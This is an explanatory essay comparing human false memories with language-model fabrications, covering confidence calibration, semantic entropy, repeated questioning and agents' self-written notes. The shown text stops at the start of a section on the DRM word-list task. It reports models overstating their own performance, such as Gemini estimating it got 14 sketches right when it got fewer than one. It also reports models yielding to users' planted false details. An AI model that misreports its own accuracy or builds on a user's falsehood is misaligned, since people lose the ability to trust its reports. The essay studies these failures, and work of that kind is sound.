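A second test could build on a small result from Bower and colleagues. Some of the sentences they showed students described actions that none of the related stories had mentioned, such as entering the dentist's office. Students were more inclined to think they had read these sentences when they had read more of the stories, with an average rating of 3.49 after one story and 4.75 after two or three. The researchers were cautious about this result because they had few such sentences and had not balanced them across the conditions. Students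 who had forgotten the details may also have reasoned that one of several stories probably mentioned the action.

With a model, researchers could vary the number of related reports that leave out the same expected detail, such as the police closing the road, and then ask whether one of the reports mentioned it. If the model's answers depend on how often such reports mention the detail, it should answer yes less often as more reports leave it out. If they depend on how strongly the model associates the detail with the subject, it should answer yes more often.

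## Does confidence come apart from accuracy in the same way?

A person who mistakenly reports seeing books in an office may say "I suppose there were books" or "I can still see them", and only the first answer gives the listener a reason to check. Psychologists measure how well a speaker's confidence reflects their accuracy in two ways, and a speaker can do well on one and badly on the other.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. *Resolution* is how well confidence separates a speaker's right answers from the wrong ones. Suppose Anna and Ben answer the same ten questions, and each gets six right:

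| | Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% each | 60% each | 60% | 60% |
| Ben | 95% each | 85% each | 91% | 60% |

Anna is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't indicate which four answers are wrong. Although Ben is badly overconfident, his resolution is perfect, so anyone who notices the pattern can discard every answer he gives with less than 90% confidence and keep only true ones.

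A common measure of resolution is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer comes with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Anna scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and Ben scores 1. Someone reading a list of supposed bridge collapses mostly needs resolution, to know which entries to doubt. Calibration matters more to someone who reads "90% sure" as a 90% chance of being right.

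### Where were you when you heard?

In 1977 Roger Brown and James Kulik coined the term *flashbulb memory* for people's vivid memories of hearing shocking news. They thought the brain might preserve such moments somewhat as a photograph does.

The day after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, students at Emory University wrote down how they had heard about it. *Phantom flashbulbs* (Neisser and Harsch, 1992) reports what 44 of them remembered when asked again about two and a half years later. One student, RT, first wrote that she was in her religion class when some people walked in talking about the explosion, and that she watched the coverage in her room after class. In 1988 she wrote that she had been watching television with her roommate when a news flash came on. She gave the highest possible confidence rating to her memory of where she was, what she was doing, who was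 with her, how she heard and how she felt.

The New Yorker's *You Have No Idea What Happened* concludes that nothing RT remembered was accurate. That seems slightly too harsh, because according to her first account, she watched the news in her room later that day. She may have remembered a real event but placed it at the wrong time.

On average, the students scored about 3 out of 7 for agreement with their first accounts, and a quarter scored zero. Their average confidence was 4.17 out of 5. These figures don't measure calibration, because someone who picks 4 on a five-point scale isn't claiming to be right 80% of the time. But the students were clearly much surer than they should have been. In interviews in 1989, they tried to explain why their stories had changed. *Flashbulb Memories as Narrative Tales* (Harsch, 2010) reports that they felt the changed versions better matched the picture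 in their minds.

The Challenger study had no ordinary memories for comparison, but Talarico and Rubin (2003) included them in *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories*. On 12 September 2001, they asked 54 Duke University students how they had heard about the previous day's attacks, and asked about an everyday event from the days before, such as a party. A third of the students answered the same questions again after one week, a third after six weeks and a third after 32 weeks.

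The students' memories of September 11 and of everyday events became less consistent at about the same rate. Their belief in the everyday memories and their ratings of how vivid those memories were also fell, but both stayed high for September 11. Students who had reacted more strongly at first, for example with a pounding heart, later believed more firmly in their memories of the attacks, but those memories were no more consistent. *Flashbulb memories are special after all; in phenomenology, not accuracy* (Talarico and Rubin, 2007) reports the same difference in belief over a full year.

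Consistency is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because a person can repeat the same mistake. Still, the everyday memories show that people's confidence can fall as their memories get worse. It doesn't fall when memories stay vivid for some other reason, such as strong emotion.

In a 2006 survey described in *Evaluating witness testimony*, 95% of 64 memory experts agreed that things other than accuracy can influence a witness's confidence. John Wixted and Gary Wells argued in 2017 that confidence can still be very informative if police record it at the first identification and run the line-up well. The line-up should contain only one suspect, who doesn't stand out. The officer in charge shouldn't know who the suspect is, and should warn the witness that the culprit may not be there. Wixted and Wells concluded that under these conditions, highly confident witnesses are usually right and hesitant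 ones are wrong much more often.

This is compatible with the Challenger results. Witnesses at trial state their confidence after months of retelling, and perhaps after hearing that the police agree with them. RT gave confidence ratings more than two years after the explosion. Human confidence can therefore distinguish accurate memories from false ones well early on and lose much of that ability later.

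### Three measures of a model's confidence

Suppose someone asks a model when a bridge collapsed, and it answers "1987". Researchers could measure its confidence in three ways:

1. The probability of its words. The model might have given "1987" a probability of 30% when it wrote it.
2. The certainty it states. If asked, the model might write that it is 95% sure.
3. The agreement among repeated answers. If the researchers ask ten times in separate conversations, perhaps four answers are "1987" and the rest are other years.

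These can disagree because they measure different things. A stated percentage is text the model generates, and it may reflect how people usually express certainty more than anything about the particular answer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* points out that part of the problem may be that models fail to communicate uncertainty they do have. Gemma's tendency to answer that it knew unfamiliar names may be an example.

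The probability of the words can understate a model's confidence in its answer. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, but the model divides its probability among them, so each one can look improbable even if the model almost never gives any other city.

### Counting meanings instead of words

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, got round this by measuring agreement between meanings. Their method has four steps:

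1. Ask the model the same question about ten times, with a setting that lets its answers vary.
2. Use a language model, or a program built for the purpose, to check each pair of answers. If each answer implies the other, put them in the same group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. If the model's probabilities aren't available, use the share of answers in each group instead.
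4. Calculate the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out the probabilities are.

If *p* is the share of each group, then:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

When all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If seven give one year, two give another and one gives a third, it is about 0.80. If all ten give different years, it is 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

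Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of question sets and models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy based on exact wording scored 0.69, and a method that had the model judge whether its own answer was true scored 0.70.

They also adapted the method to longer text, which is closer to what Volokh got from ChatGPT. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little else written about them online, and split the biographies into 150 factual claims. A model then wrote questions that each claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered every question three more times. Claims whose answers kept changing were more likely to be false.

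The grouping step can wrongly separate answers that agree. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method raised a false alarm. In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) replace the strict groups with degrees of similarity, so an answer can partly belong to several groups. They report more stable results, particularly when there are few answers to compare or the similarity judgments are unreliable.

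But even with better grouping, semantic entropy can't flag a wrong answer that a model gives every time, because the entropy is then zero. This is its main limitation, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. For the same reason, the method would have missed the error in RT's story if she had told it the same way ten times in 1988.

### People and chatbots on the same tasks

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of people's and models' confidence. In its five studies, people and chatbots did the same tasks, such as predicting football results and answering trivia questions, and reported how confident they were in each answer.

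One task was a drawing game like Pictionary. People and chatbots guessed what 20 quick sketches showed. They also estimated how many they would get right, after a short practice round, and how many they had got right at the end. The averages were:

| | Right | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

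People's estimates became somewhat more accurate after doing the task, while both chatbots' estimates got worse. On average, Gemini got fewer than one of the 20 sketches right, then estimated that it had got more than 14.

The models were much more similar to people in resolution. The AUROC was 0.79 for people, 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Gemini, although Gemini's figure is based on fewer than 30 right answers out of 600. ChatGPT was therefore fairly similar to Ben in the earlier example. It was overconfident at the end, but its confidence was still higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

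The results were different for the trivia questions, which asked whether a number was above or below a given value. People's confidence did not distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's AUROC was 0.65, and it slightly underestimated how well it had done. People also underestimated their performance, guessing afterwards that they had got fewer than ten of the 22 questions right, when they could expect 11 by chance.

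Across all five studies, models' resolution was better than people's in 10 comparisons, equal in 14 and worse in 4. Most of the chatbots were overconfident most of the time, as people often are. Neither was clearly better overall on these tasks, and they differed more consistently in whether their confidence judgments improved after the task. Cash and colleagues suggest that people draw on their experience of how hard it was to come up with an answer, and that models have no such experience. Claude 3.5 Haiku did improve after both of the tasks it was tested on, so this explanation can't hold for every model in every case.

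Giving an answer may also raise a model's confidence in it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in an answer when it was their own and when it came from a user. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the user gave the answer but as high as 60% when the model did. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that asking for a model's confidence in a separate request, before it answers, reduces overconfidence. The order of questions therefore matters in any comparison with people. Those asked about the Challenger news rated their memories after answering.

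These tasks compare how people and models judge their answers in general. None of them required anyone to remember an event from their own life, so they can't show whether a fabricated bridge collapse comes with the kind of conviction RT had.

### Have newer models improved?

On some tasks, some models' stated confidence tracks their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst with 0.367. Two models beat the only human tester. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were generally better calibrated, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

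How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy depends heavily on the type of question. *BAS* (2026) tested 12 models and found that the large ones were almost perfectly calibrated on multiple-choice medical questions, but even leading models were severely overconfident on harder tests. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to tell a teenager's writing from other people's. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so stated confidence was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. This study covered only one narrow task, though.

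A more extreme case comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 61.7%, and it settled 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by estimating 50% for every conjecture.

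The selection probably made this look worse, because a model that overestimates its chances on some problems and underestimates them on others will pick mostly the ones it overestimates. The study also measured predictions about future work, not claims about facts. It shows that a very capable model can still be a poor judge of its own abilities, but it provides little evidence about fabricated events.

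High confidence can be statistically associated with accuracy and still be almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, GPT-4o rated its confidence at 8 or higher on 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones, a statistically significant difference. But it was right on 71% of the questions where it was highly confident, compared with 70% of all the questions.

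### Being sure and wrong about a known fact

These results concern stated certainty. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) also found confident errors with the other two measures, on questions the model could answer correctly. They chose trivia questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly. Then they put ordinary text before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and examined the questions the model now got wrong.

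An answer counted as certain if the model's certainty was above the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of wrong answers were still above it. In the chat version of Mistral 7B, about 20% of wrong answers began with a word that the model had given a probability of at least 90%. In the version without chat training, about 20% began with a word given a probability of at least 50%, so training the model as an assistant seems to have made its errors more confident.

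These errors were partly systematic. When Simhi and colleagues used a different introductory text, many of the same questions again produced confident errors. On one set of questions, Mistral's two sets of confident errors overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for errors picked at random. The larger Gemma 2 27B was at least as prone to confident errors as the 9B version.

This is solid evidence that some wrong answers come with high certainty by every available measure, but it is less clear that these errors resemble false memories. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, although they know that it was Noah. They haven't misremembered the story, and would get it right if asked another way. The errors that Simhi and colleagues collected are similar, because the model had already shown that it could answer correctly, whereas a model that invents a bridge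 collapse usually has no correct answer to give.

### Which fabrications stay the same?

False memories tend to last. Kay found that people stuck to their own first versions of Bartlett's story even after hearing the original again. In their review *Flashbulb Memories*, Hirst and Phelps argue that repetition best characterises flashbulb memories, even though they involve forgetting and distortion. False memories also often feel like real ones, as when people say they "remember" hearing a word that was not on a list they had heard.

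However, the stability is mostly in the main points. When Talarico and Rubin counted the details that changed between sessions, 42% were answers to a question asking for any other distinctive details, and people often listed different ones each time.

Many fabrications are much less stable than this. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one birthday, even though the birthday was the main point. A person who named a different month each day would seem to be guessing rather than reporting a false memory.

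The comparison is a little unfair, though, because people can remember what they said last time, while a model in a new conversation can't use its earlier answers unless someone supplies them. Some of the stability of human false memories may come from remembering the last telling. If so, a model would look less stable than a person even if both produced their first answers in the same way.

Kim and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions in many different wordings, then sorted the questions the models originally got wrong by whether the errors persisted. When the instructions asked only for an answer, the models got 62% of these questions right under at least one wording and 36% wrong under all of them. When one of the instructions also allowed "I don't know", the models were wrong every time and never expressed doubt on only 4%. So the models would have expressed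 doubt about many of their most persistent errors if the instructions had allowed it.

But a model can be wrong every time without giving the same wrong answer every time. DeepSeek's three dates would count as a persistent error by this definition, as long as no other wording produced the right date. Kim and colleagues call persistent errors "confabulations", whereas Farquhar and colleagues use that word for answers that change arbitrarily, so the two papers' results on confabulations are about different things.

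In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested whether 16 older open models would change their answers to multiple-choice questions after changes that shouldn't matter, such as shuffling the options. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, the models' accuracy hardly moved, but most of them changed their answers to about half of the questions or more. Llama 2 13B Chat got 35% right and changed its answer to 61% of the questions at least once. Llama 3 8B Instruct was equally accurate but changed its answer to only 31%. In one example, it kept choosing tetracycline for a pregnant woman, despite the drug's known risks in pregnancy.

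On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, most errors stayed the same. This makes sense because the training text repeats popular myths many times, but may contain nothing that favours one wrong answer to an obscure medical question over another. The contrast may also be partly due to the method, since Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the answer options for the medical questions but only the order of the worked examples for the misconceptions. If the training-text explanation is right, fabrications about rare events should mostly be unstable.

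Stable, confident fabrications look more like false memories than unstable ones do, but a model can produce them in at least two ways that have little to do with misremembering. It may have learned a falsehood that many people wrote down, just as a person can believe a myth without having a false memory. Or it may have a strong default guess, such as a flood as the cause of any bridge collapse, which it gives consistently even for a bridge it has learned nothing about.

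The closest match to a human false memory would be a false answer that the model gives under nearly every wording of the question, but does not give for invented events of the same kind, and that does not appear in its training text. The resemblance would be stronger if the answer also combined real details wrongly, as RT seems to have done with the television in her room. Nobody appears to have counted how many fabrications meet these conditions. Counting them would require a model with public training data.

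Such errors would also be the hardest to catch. Ganesh and colleagues tested four detection methods on three sets of questions, 12 combinations in all. The scores differed significantly between answers that stayed the same and answers that changed in 11 combinations, but between right and wrong answers in only six. They conclude that these methods detect consistency and not correctness. That is a bit too strong, but a wrong answer that never changes clearly has a good chance of going undetected.

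Signals from inside the model may do better. Kim and colleagues compared methods that read the model's internal activity with methods that look for expressions of doubt or for disagreement between answers. The internal signals were best at detecting answers that were wrong however the question was worded. But when the models could say "I don't know", the uncertainty-based methods missed, on average, half of the persistent errors that remained, though this varied widely between methods.

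## Do invented events grow when the question is asked again?

An error that never changes is hard to detect, but an error can also become more convincing by gaining detail. When Volokh asked ChatGPT to say more about R.R.'s supposed guilty plea, the next answer specified the amount of the fine. People's false memories can gain detail in a similar way, and one of the best-known examples comes from a 14-year-old boy called Chris.

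In *The Formation of False Memories*, Loftus and Pickrell (1995) describe how researchers gave a participant named Chris short accounts of four events from his childhood. Three were true. In the fourth, which his older brother helped make up, Chris got lost in a shopping mall at age five and an elderly man found him crying. Every day for five days, Chris wrote down what he remembered about each event. He began to remember that the man was "really cool", that he had been afraid of never seeing his family again, and that his mother had scolded him. A few weeks later he also remembered that the man was balding and wore glasses and a blue flannel shirt. When the researchers told him that one of the four events was false, he guessed that it was one of the true ones.

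Growth in a false memory can mean that more people come to report the event, that they become surer of it, or that their reports gain detail. Only the last is elaboration, and the larger experiments mostly measured the first two.

### Lost in the mall

Loftus and Pickrell tried a similar story on 24 adults. Each read about three true events and one false one in a booklet and wrote down what they remembered. Interviewers then pressed them for details in two interviews, one to two weeks apart. Seven people said in the booklet that they remembered at least part of the false event, and six did in each interview, so the number did not grow. Among the five people with complete ratings, the average clarity of the false memories rose from 2.8 to 3.6 out of ten between the interviews, while that of their true memories stayed at 6.3, but five people are too few to conclude much.

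Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Mall Again*, repeated the experiment with 123 people in Ireland and got a different pattern. The share of events that people remembered at least partly was:

| | Written survey | First interview | Second interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| True events | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| False event | 15% | 19% | 35% |

The number of people with what the researchers classed as a full memory of getting lost rose from two to ten.

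These figures come from researchers who read the reports and judged whether they described a memory. The participants were more cautious. At the end, 14% said they remembered getting lost, and another 52% said they didn't remember it but believed it had happened. Only eight of the 18 people whose earlier survey answers the researchers had counted as a false memory said at the end that they remembered the event. Nine of the other 105 also said they remembered it.

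The 35% figure is also in dispute. According to *Current state of 'lost in the mall'*, Andrews and Brewin checked the reports for six details of the suggested story, such as crying and getting help from an elderly woman. People with supposed false memories mentioned fewer than 1.5 of the six on average, and Andrews and Brewin argued that the real rate could be as low as 4%. Murphy and a colleague replied that people wouldn't naturally mention some of these details, such as being five years old. The count also doesn't measure elaboration, because it covers only details that the researchers supplied, not new ones that people added.

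In an interview printed by Murphy and colleagues, a participant who had earlier remembered nothing described running down some stairs into a shop and meeting an old woman. When the interviewer asked what the woman looked like, the participant said she had grey hair and a navy skirt, and remarked that it was weird to remember that. The interviewer also asked how the participant's mother had reacted and how old the participant had been, but the participant didn't know.

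The skirt is a good example of elaboration. Much like the $50,000 fine, it appeared in reply to a request for more detail. But the participant also left two of the interviewer's questions unanswered, so people who are building a false memory can evidently still notice that parts of it are missing.

An experiment by Wade and colleagues, described in the same review, gives stronger evidence that detail grows. They showed 20 students doctored photographs of themselves as children in a hot air balloon. The researchers counted seven students as having at least a partial false memory after the first of three interviews, and ten after the third. The early reports were fragments, but by the last interview students were describing surroundings and feelings that were not in the photograph. A Norwegian experiment, also with 20 students, had similar results using a picture of a ride on a Viking ship.

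We can't tell how common this is from the largest collection of such reports. Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, judged 423 reports by the same criteria. They classed 30.4% as false memories and found that another 23% of people had accepted the event to some degree. But they counted a report as a false memory only if it went beyond the suggested story, so every false memory in the 30.4% includes some elaboration by definition, and the figure doesn't measure how often elaboration occurs. They also judged what people had said by the final interview and didn't measure how it had changed since the first.

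### Imagining, inventing and simply trying again

The interviewers in these experiments told people that a relative remembered the event, asked for details, and asked again later. Other experiments separate these techniques.

Imagining an event can contribute to a false memory of it. In the studies that Scoboria and colleagues pooled, 37.3% of people formed a false memory when researchers had them imagine the event, compared with 19.0% when researchers did not. The studies differed in other ways too, so imagination may not explain the whole gap. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* lists an experiment by Hyman and Pentland that made the comparison within one study. The researchers told 65 students they had once spilt a punchbowl at a wedding. Of those who only thought about the event, 12% reported some false recollection, compared with 36% of those guided to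 imagine it.

Garry, Manning and colleagues (1996) did not use relatives or their stories. They asked people how confident they were that various childhood events had happened to them, such as breaking a window or being rescued from the water by a lifeguard. They then had people imagine some of the events and asked again. People became more confident about the events they had imagined, which psychologists call *imagination inflation*. University of Washington Magazine's *‘Imagination inflation’ makes childhood events seem real, study finds* describes a list of 40 events, with two weeks between the first ratings and the imagining.

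Critics pointed out in 2001 that very low ratings tend to rise the second time anyway, because some of them were low by chance. Garry and colleagues agreed that this had happened in their data. But it should have affected all the low-rated events equally, and ratings rose more for the events people had imagined. Later experiments found a similar effect when people only explained how an event could have happened, or paraphrased a description of it. This makes the effect easier to look for in a language model, which can explain and paraphrase whether or not it can imagine anything.

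A person can also invent a detail under pressure and later mistake it for a memory. In 2008, Quin Chrobak and Maria Zaragoza forced witnesses to make up answers about things they had not seen, and the witnesses later reported some of their inventions freely. *Forced fabrication*, as this is called, differs from the shopping mall experiments because the false content comes from the witness. According to the source-monitoring account, the witness remembers the answer but forgets having made it up.

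Asking again can also help. People can recall more of a poem or a set of pictures when they try again soon afterwards. In Murphy's experiment, the number of true events remembered rose by 45 between the survey and the second interview, from 276 to 321 out of 368, while the number of people reporting the false event rose by 25, from 18 to 43 out of 123. Murphy's interviewers pushed for details and gave hints, so a neutral question might have had a better result.

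Whether repeated questioning adds more true reports or more false ones depends heavily on how many of the events are real. In the experiment, where three-quarters of the events were true, reports rose by 12 percentage points for true events and 20 points for the false one. The rise for true events was smaller partly because people already remembered most of them. If an interviewer asked about ten real events and 90 false ones, and the same increases applied, repeated questioning would add about one true report and 18 false ones. Asking again about rare events could therefore do much more harm than asking again about a person's ordinary childhood.

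### What happens over a conversation with a model?

The best recent evidence on models comes from the main part of *HALLUHARD*, by Fan and colleagues. A model first answers a question about law, medicine, research or programming. A second model, playing the user, then reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question. There are two follow-ups, so each conversation contains three answers. Outside programming, the instructions require the model to cite a source for its factual claims, and an automatic judge checks a sample of the claims against those sources. In programming, the judge checks for packages and functions that don't exist.

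In law, medicine and research, error rates rose over the conversation. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes, and they often saw the same false references come back. To check this, they counted how many wrong references in the first answers to research questions returned later:

| Model | Wrong references in first answers | Returned later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 20.5% |
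| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 152 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 223 | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 331 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 433 | 3.7% |

GPT-5.2 gave far fewer wrong references than GPT-5 but repeated a much larger share of them. So a model can make fewer errors than its predecessor and still be more likely to repeat the ones it makes.

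The table gives only limited support to the idea that models build on their mistakes. About 80% to 96% of the wrong references were never repeated, so most wrong references in later answers were probably new. New errors can still depend on old ones, since a model that has invented a court case may then invent an appeal, but counting repeated references can't detect this. A reference that is repeated unchanged has persisted, but elaboration would require adding something new about it.

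The follow-up questions could also explain the rise. For the legal conversations, Fan and colleagues told the second model to ask a specific question about precedents, cases or principles. A question about a narrow point of law is often harder than a general one, so the error rate might have risen even if the first answer had no errors.

In programming conversations, by contrast, the error rate fell. Fan and colleagues noticed that these conversations usually began with a broad request to build something and narrowed to fixing one function, which left the model less opportunity to invent things. The model's earlier mistakes were in context here too, so their presence is evidently not enough to make later answers worse, and what the next question asks for may matter more.

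Most of the errors in *HALLUHARD* are also less dramatic than an invented scandal. The judge counts a claim as an error if the cited source exists but doesn't support it. When GPT-5.2 with reasoning answered research questions without web search, 28% of its claims had a faulty reference and 74% had content that the source did not support. False claims became more common over a conversation, but the results don't show whether any particular false claim became more detailed.

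### Why might a model add detail?

There are at least three possible causes, and the R.R. exchange involved all of them.

The first is the model's own earlier text. A model writes what is likely to follow the text in its context, and a report that a man pleaded guilty to fraud usually continues with the sentence he received, not with a retraction. Computer scientists call it *snowballing* when one error leads to others like this. Models can also be much more confident in a wrong answer when it appears as their own than when it comes from a user, which could make them less likely to retract it.

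The model may also be yielding to the user. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) planted one false detail in clinical cases and measured how often models built on it. They describe the models as highly vulnerable, and report that removing the randomness from the models' word choice did not significantly help. The user supplied the falsehood, so the models could build on it without first making an error of their own.

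Finally, the question may require a detail. GPT-OSS usually gave a location for the invented names in *PhantomBench*, although it rarely accepted that they existed when asked directly. Each question stood alone, so the model was not building on an earlier answer. Asking for a location also presupposes that the subject exists, so the result partly reflects yielding to the user as well as the demand for detail.

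To tell these causes apart, researchers could start with invented events, so that any specific detail a model gives is false. They would collect conversations in which a model has already described such an event, change one thing at a time, and count the new details in the next answer:

| Change | Fewer new details would suggest that the cause was |
|---|---|
| Replace the model's false answer with "I don't know" | The model's own earlier text |
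| Have the user doubt the event instead of accepting it | Yielding to the user |
| Ask "What do you know about it?" instead of "What was the driver's name?" | The demand for detail |

The first two changes each need a further check. An "I don't know" in the conversation might make the model more cautious in general, so researchers should also try moving the false account, word for word, from the model's answer to the user's message. This keeps the story in the conversation but no longer presents it as the model's own. A user's doubt might prompt a model to reconsider, or the model might just be giving in. To tell which, researchers could have the user doubt real events as well. If the model withdraws true details as readily as false ones, it is giving in.

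Tests of repetition also need to control for length, because three short answers will usually contain more details than one, even if repetition itself has no effect. If a single request for a long account produces as many false details as three requests for short ones, then asking again did not cause the growth. The same applies to people. Chris wrote about the mall on five days, and nobody knows how much he would have written if the researchers had asked him only once and had him write for an hour.

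With these controls, researchers could fairly compare a model with the participant who remembered the navy skirt. They could ask both for the same series of details and record how often each declines to answer. The participant described the woman's appearance but not the mother's reaction. A model that supplied every detail would differ from people, and the difference would matter to anyone who treats missing details as a warning sign.

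### When the conversation ends

Even if models and people elaborate at the same rate, retelling affects them differently afterwards. Loftus and Pickrell propose that a person at first remembers both the suggested event and that somebody suggested it. Over time the person forgets that it was suggested, and pieces of real shopping trips and other people's stories mix with the suggestion. The next time the person tries to remember, the mixture comes to mind as a memory.

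An ordinary conversation with a model doesn't change its weights. The earlier answers stay in the context word for word, with markers showing whether the user or the model wrote each part. A model may use that information poorly, but the information doesn't fade as a person's memory does. So forgetting the source, which explains much of why false stories grow in people, can't explain why one grows within a short conversation with a model.

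Starting a new conversation removes the false story completely, although the model may of course invent another. People have no such option. Murphy and colleagues told their participants the truth at the end, and this worked for the vast majority, but three people who had reported a memory from the start still claimed to remember getting lost. (They may have been right, if their relatives had forgotten or never known.)

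A fabrication can outlast the conversation if something stores it. Somebody may publish it, as happened with the Turley story, which Bing then found on the web. The model may also record it in notes for itself. Many *agents*, systems in which a model carries out tasks over many steps, keep notes so that they can learn from experience without further training.

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, studied Reflexion, a method in which an agent that fails a task writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. They used old records of GPT-3.5 doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. Of the 50 tasks with at least one note, 16 had notes that mostly repeated earlier ones almost word for word. None of the 121 notes for those 16 tasks named the object the task was about. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 of its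 notes were about a tomato and a microwave, although the simulation gave it the correct instructions at the start of every attempt.

This resembles how people in Kay's experiment kept repeating their first versions of Bartlett's story. In both cases, an earlier error persisted despite repeated exposure to the correct version. But the agent's notes mostly stayed the same, so they are evidence of persistence rather than growth.

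Probably fewer than 121 notes were false. Dixit and colleagues classed a note as a confabulation if it failed to name the right object, so a note such as "I should have searched the drawers first" would count as one without being false. It is also unclear how much the notes harmed the agent's performance. When the researchers wiped its memory before each attempt, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first attempt instead of the seventh and eighth. It did not solve the other 14 in the ten attempts allowed, so the notes were not the only problem in those tasks.

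GPT-4o mini, a newer but still fairly old model, always named the right object, but it solved only two of the tasks and its notes were almost as repetitive as before. GPT-3.5 improved most when Dixit and colleagues stopped asking the agent what had gone wrong. Instead, they wrote a program that picked out the failed actions from the record and put them into the request for a note. The share of notes naming the right object rose from zero to 86%, and the notes became much less repetitive, but the agent solved only three of the 16 tasks. The new request also restated the task, which may account for much of the improvement in naming the object.

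Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested stronger models and made sure the experiences behind the notes were correct. They chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes. They then gave it the correct solutions one puzzle at a time and had it rewrite its general lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the 19 puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

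The researchers had picked puzzles that the model had already solved, so some of the fall could be regression to the mean, as critics said of imagination inflation. This is unlikely to be the main reason, since one version kept its perfect score. The model's average success rate also fell in a larger test, over ten repeated runs on 33 puzzles, from 58.5% without notes to 55.1% after one round of rewriting and 38.5% after ten.

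The damage looks a little like what happened to Bartlett's story. With each rewrite, the model dropped details and kept a general lesson. It sometimes merged lessons from unrelated puzzles or left out the conditions under which a lesson applied. As with people, each new version started from the last one and kept its mistakes.

Newer models did not escape this. Zhang and colleagues let four of them inspect, correct and delete their own notes while working through a long series of puzzles:

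| Model | Without notes | Best result with notes | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models did better with notes at first and then got worse. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished better than it started, so keeping notes was worthwhile for at least one model.

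An agent can avoid much of this damage by keeping the original records. In a related experiment, agents could choose between keeping a full record of a puzzle and rewriting it as a lesson. They mostly kept the record, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to rewrite. People usually have no unaltered copy of the first version unless they kept a diary or a recording.

Neither study followed an invented event from one note to the next. To do that, researchers could put a fabricated bridge collapse into an agent's notes, have the agent rewrite them ten times, and count the details it adds and loses. One group of agents would only tidy the notes, while another would also answer a question about the collapse before each rewrite. If the story grows only in the second group, the questions cause the growth. If it grows in both, rewriting alone is enough to make an agent elaborate.

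## Do the two kinds of error share a cause?

An agent's rewritten notes and a person's retold story can both lose detail but keep the general idea, possibly for different reasons. Several research groups have looked for a shared cause more directly by giving language models the DRM word-list task, in which people often falsely recognise a critical lure, such as *sleep*, that was not on the list. If models make the same error under similar conditions, the same kind of process might be responsible.

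### The missing word, with the list in view

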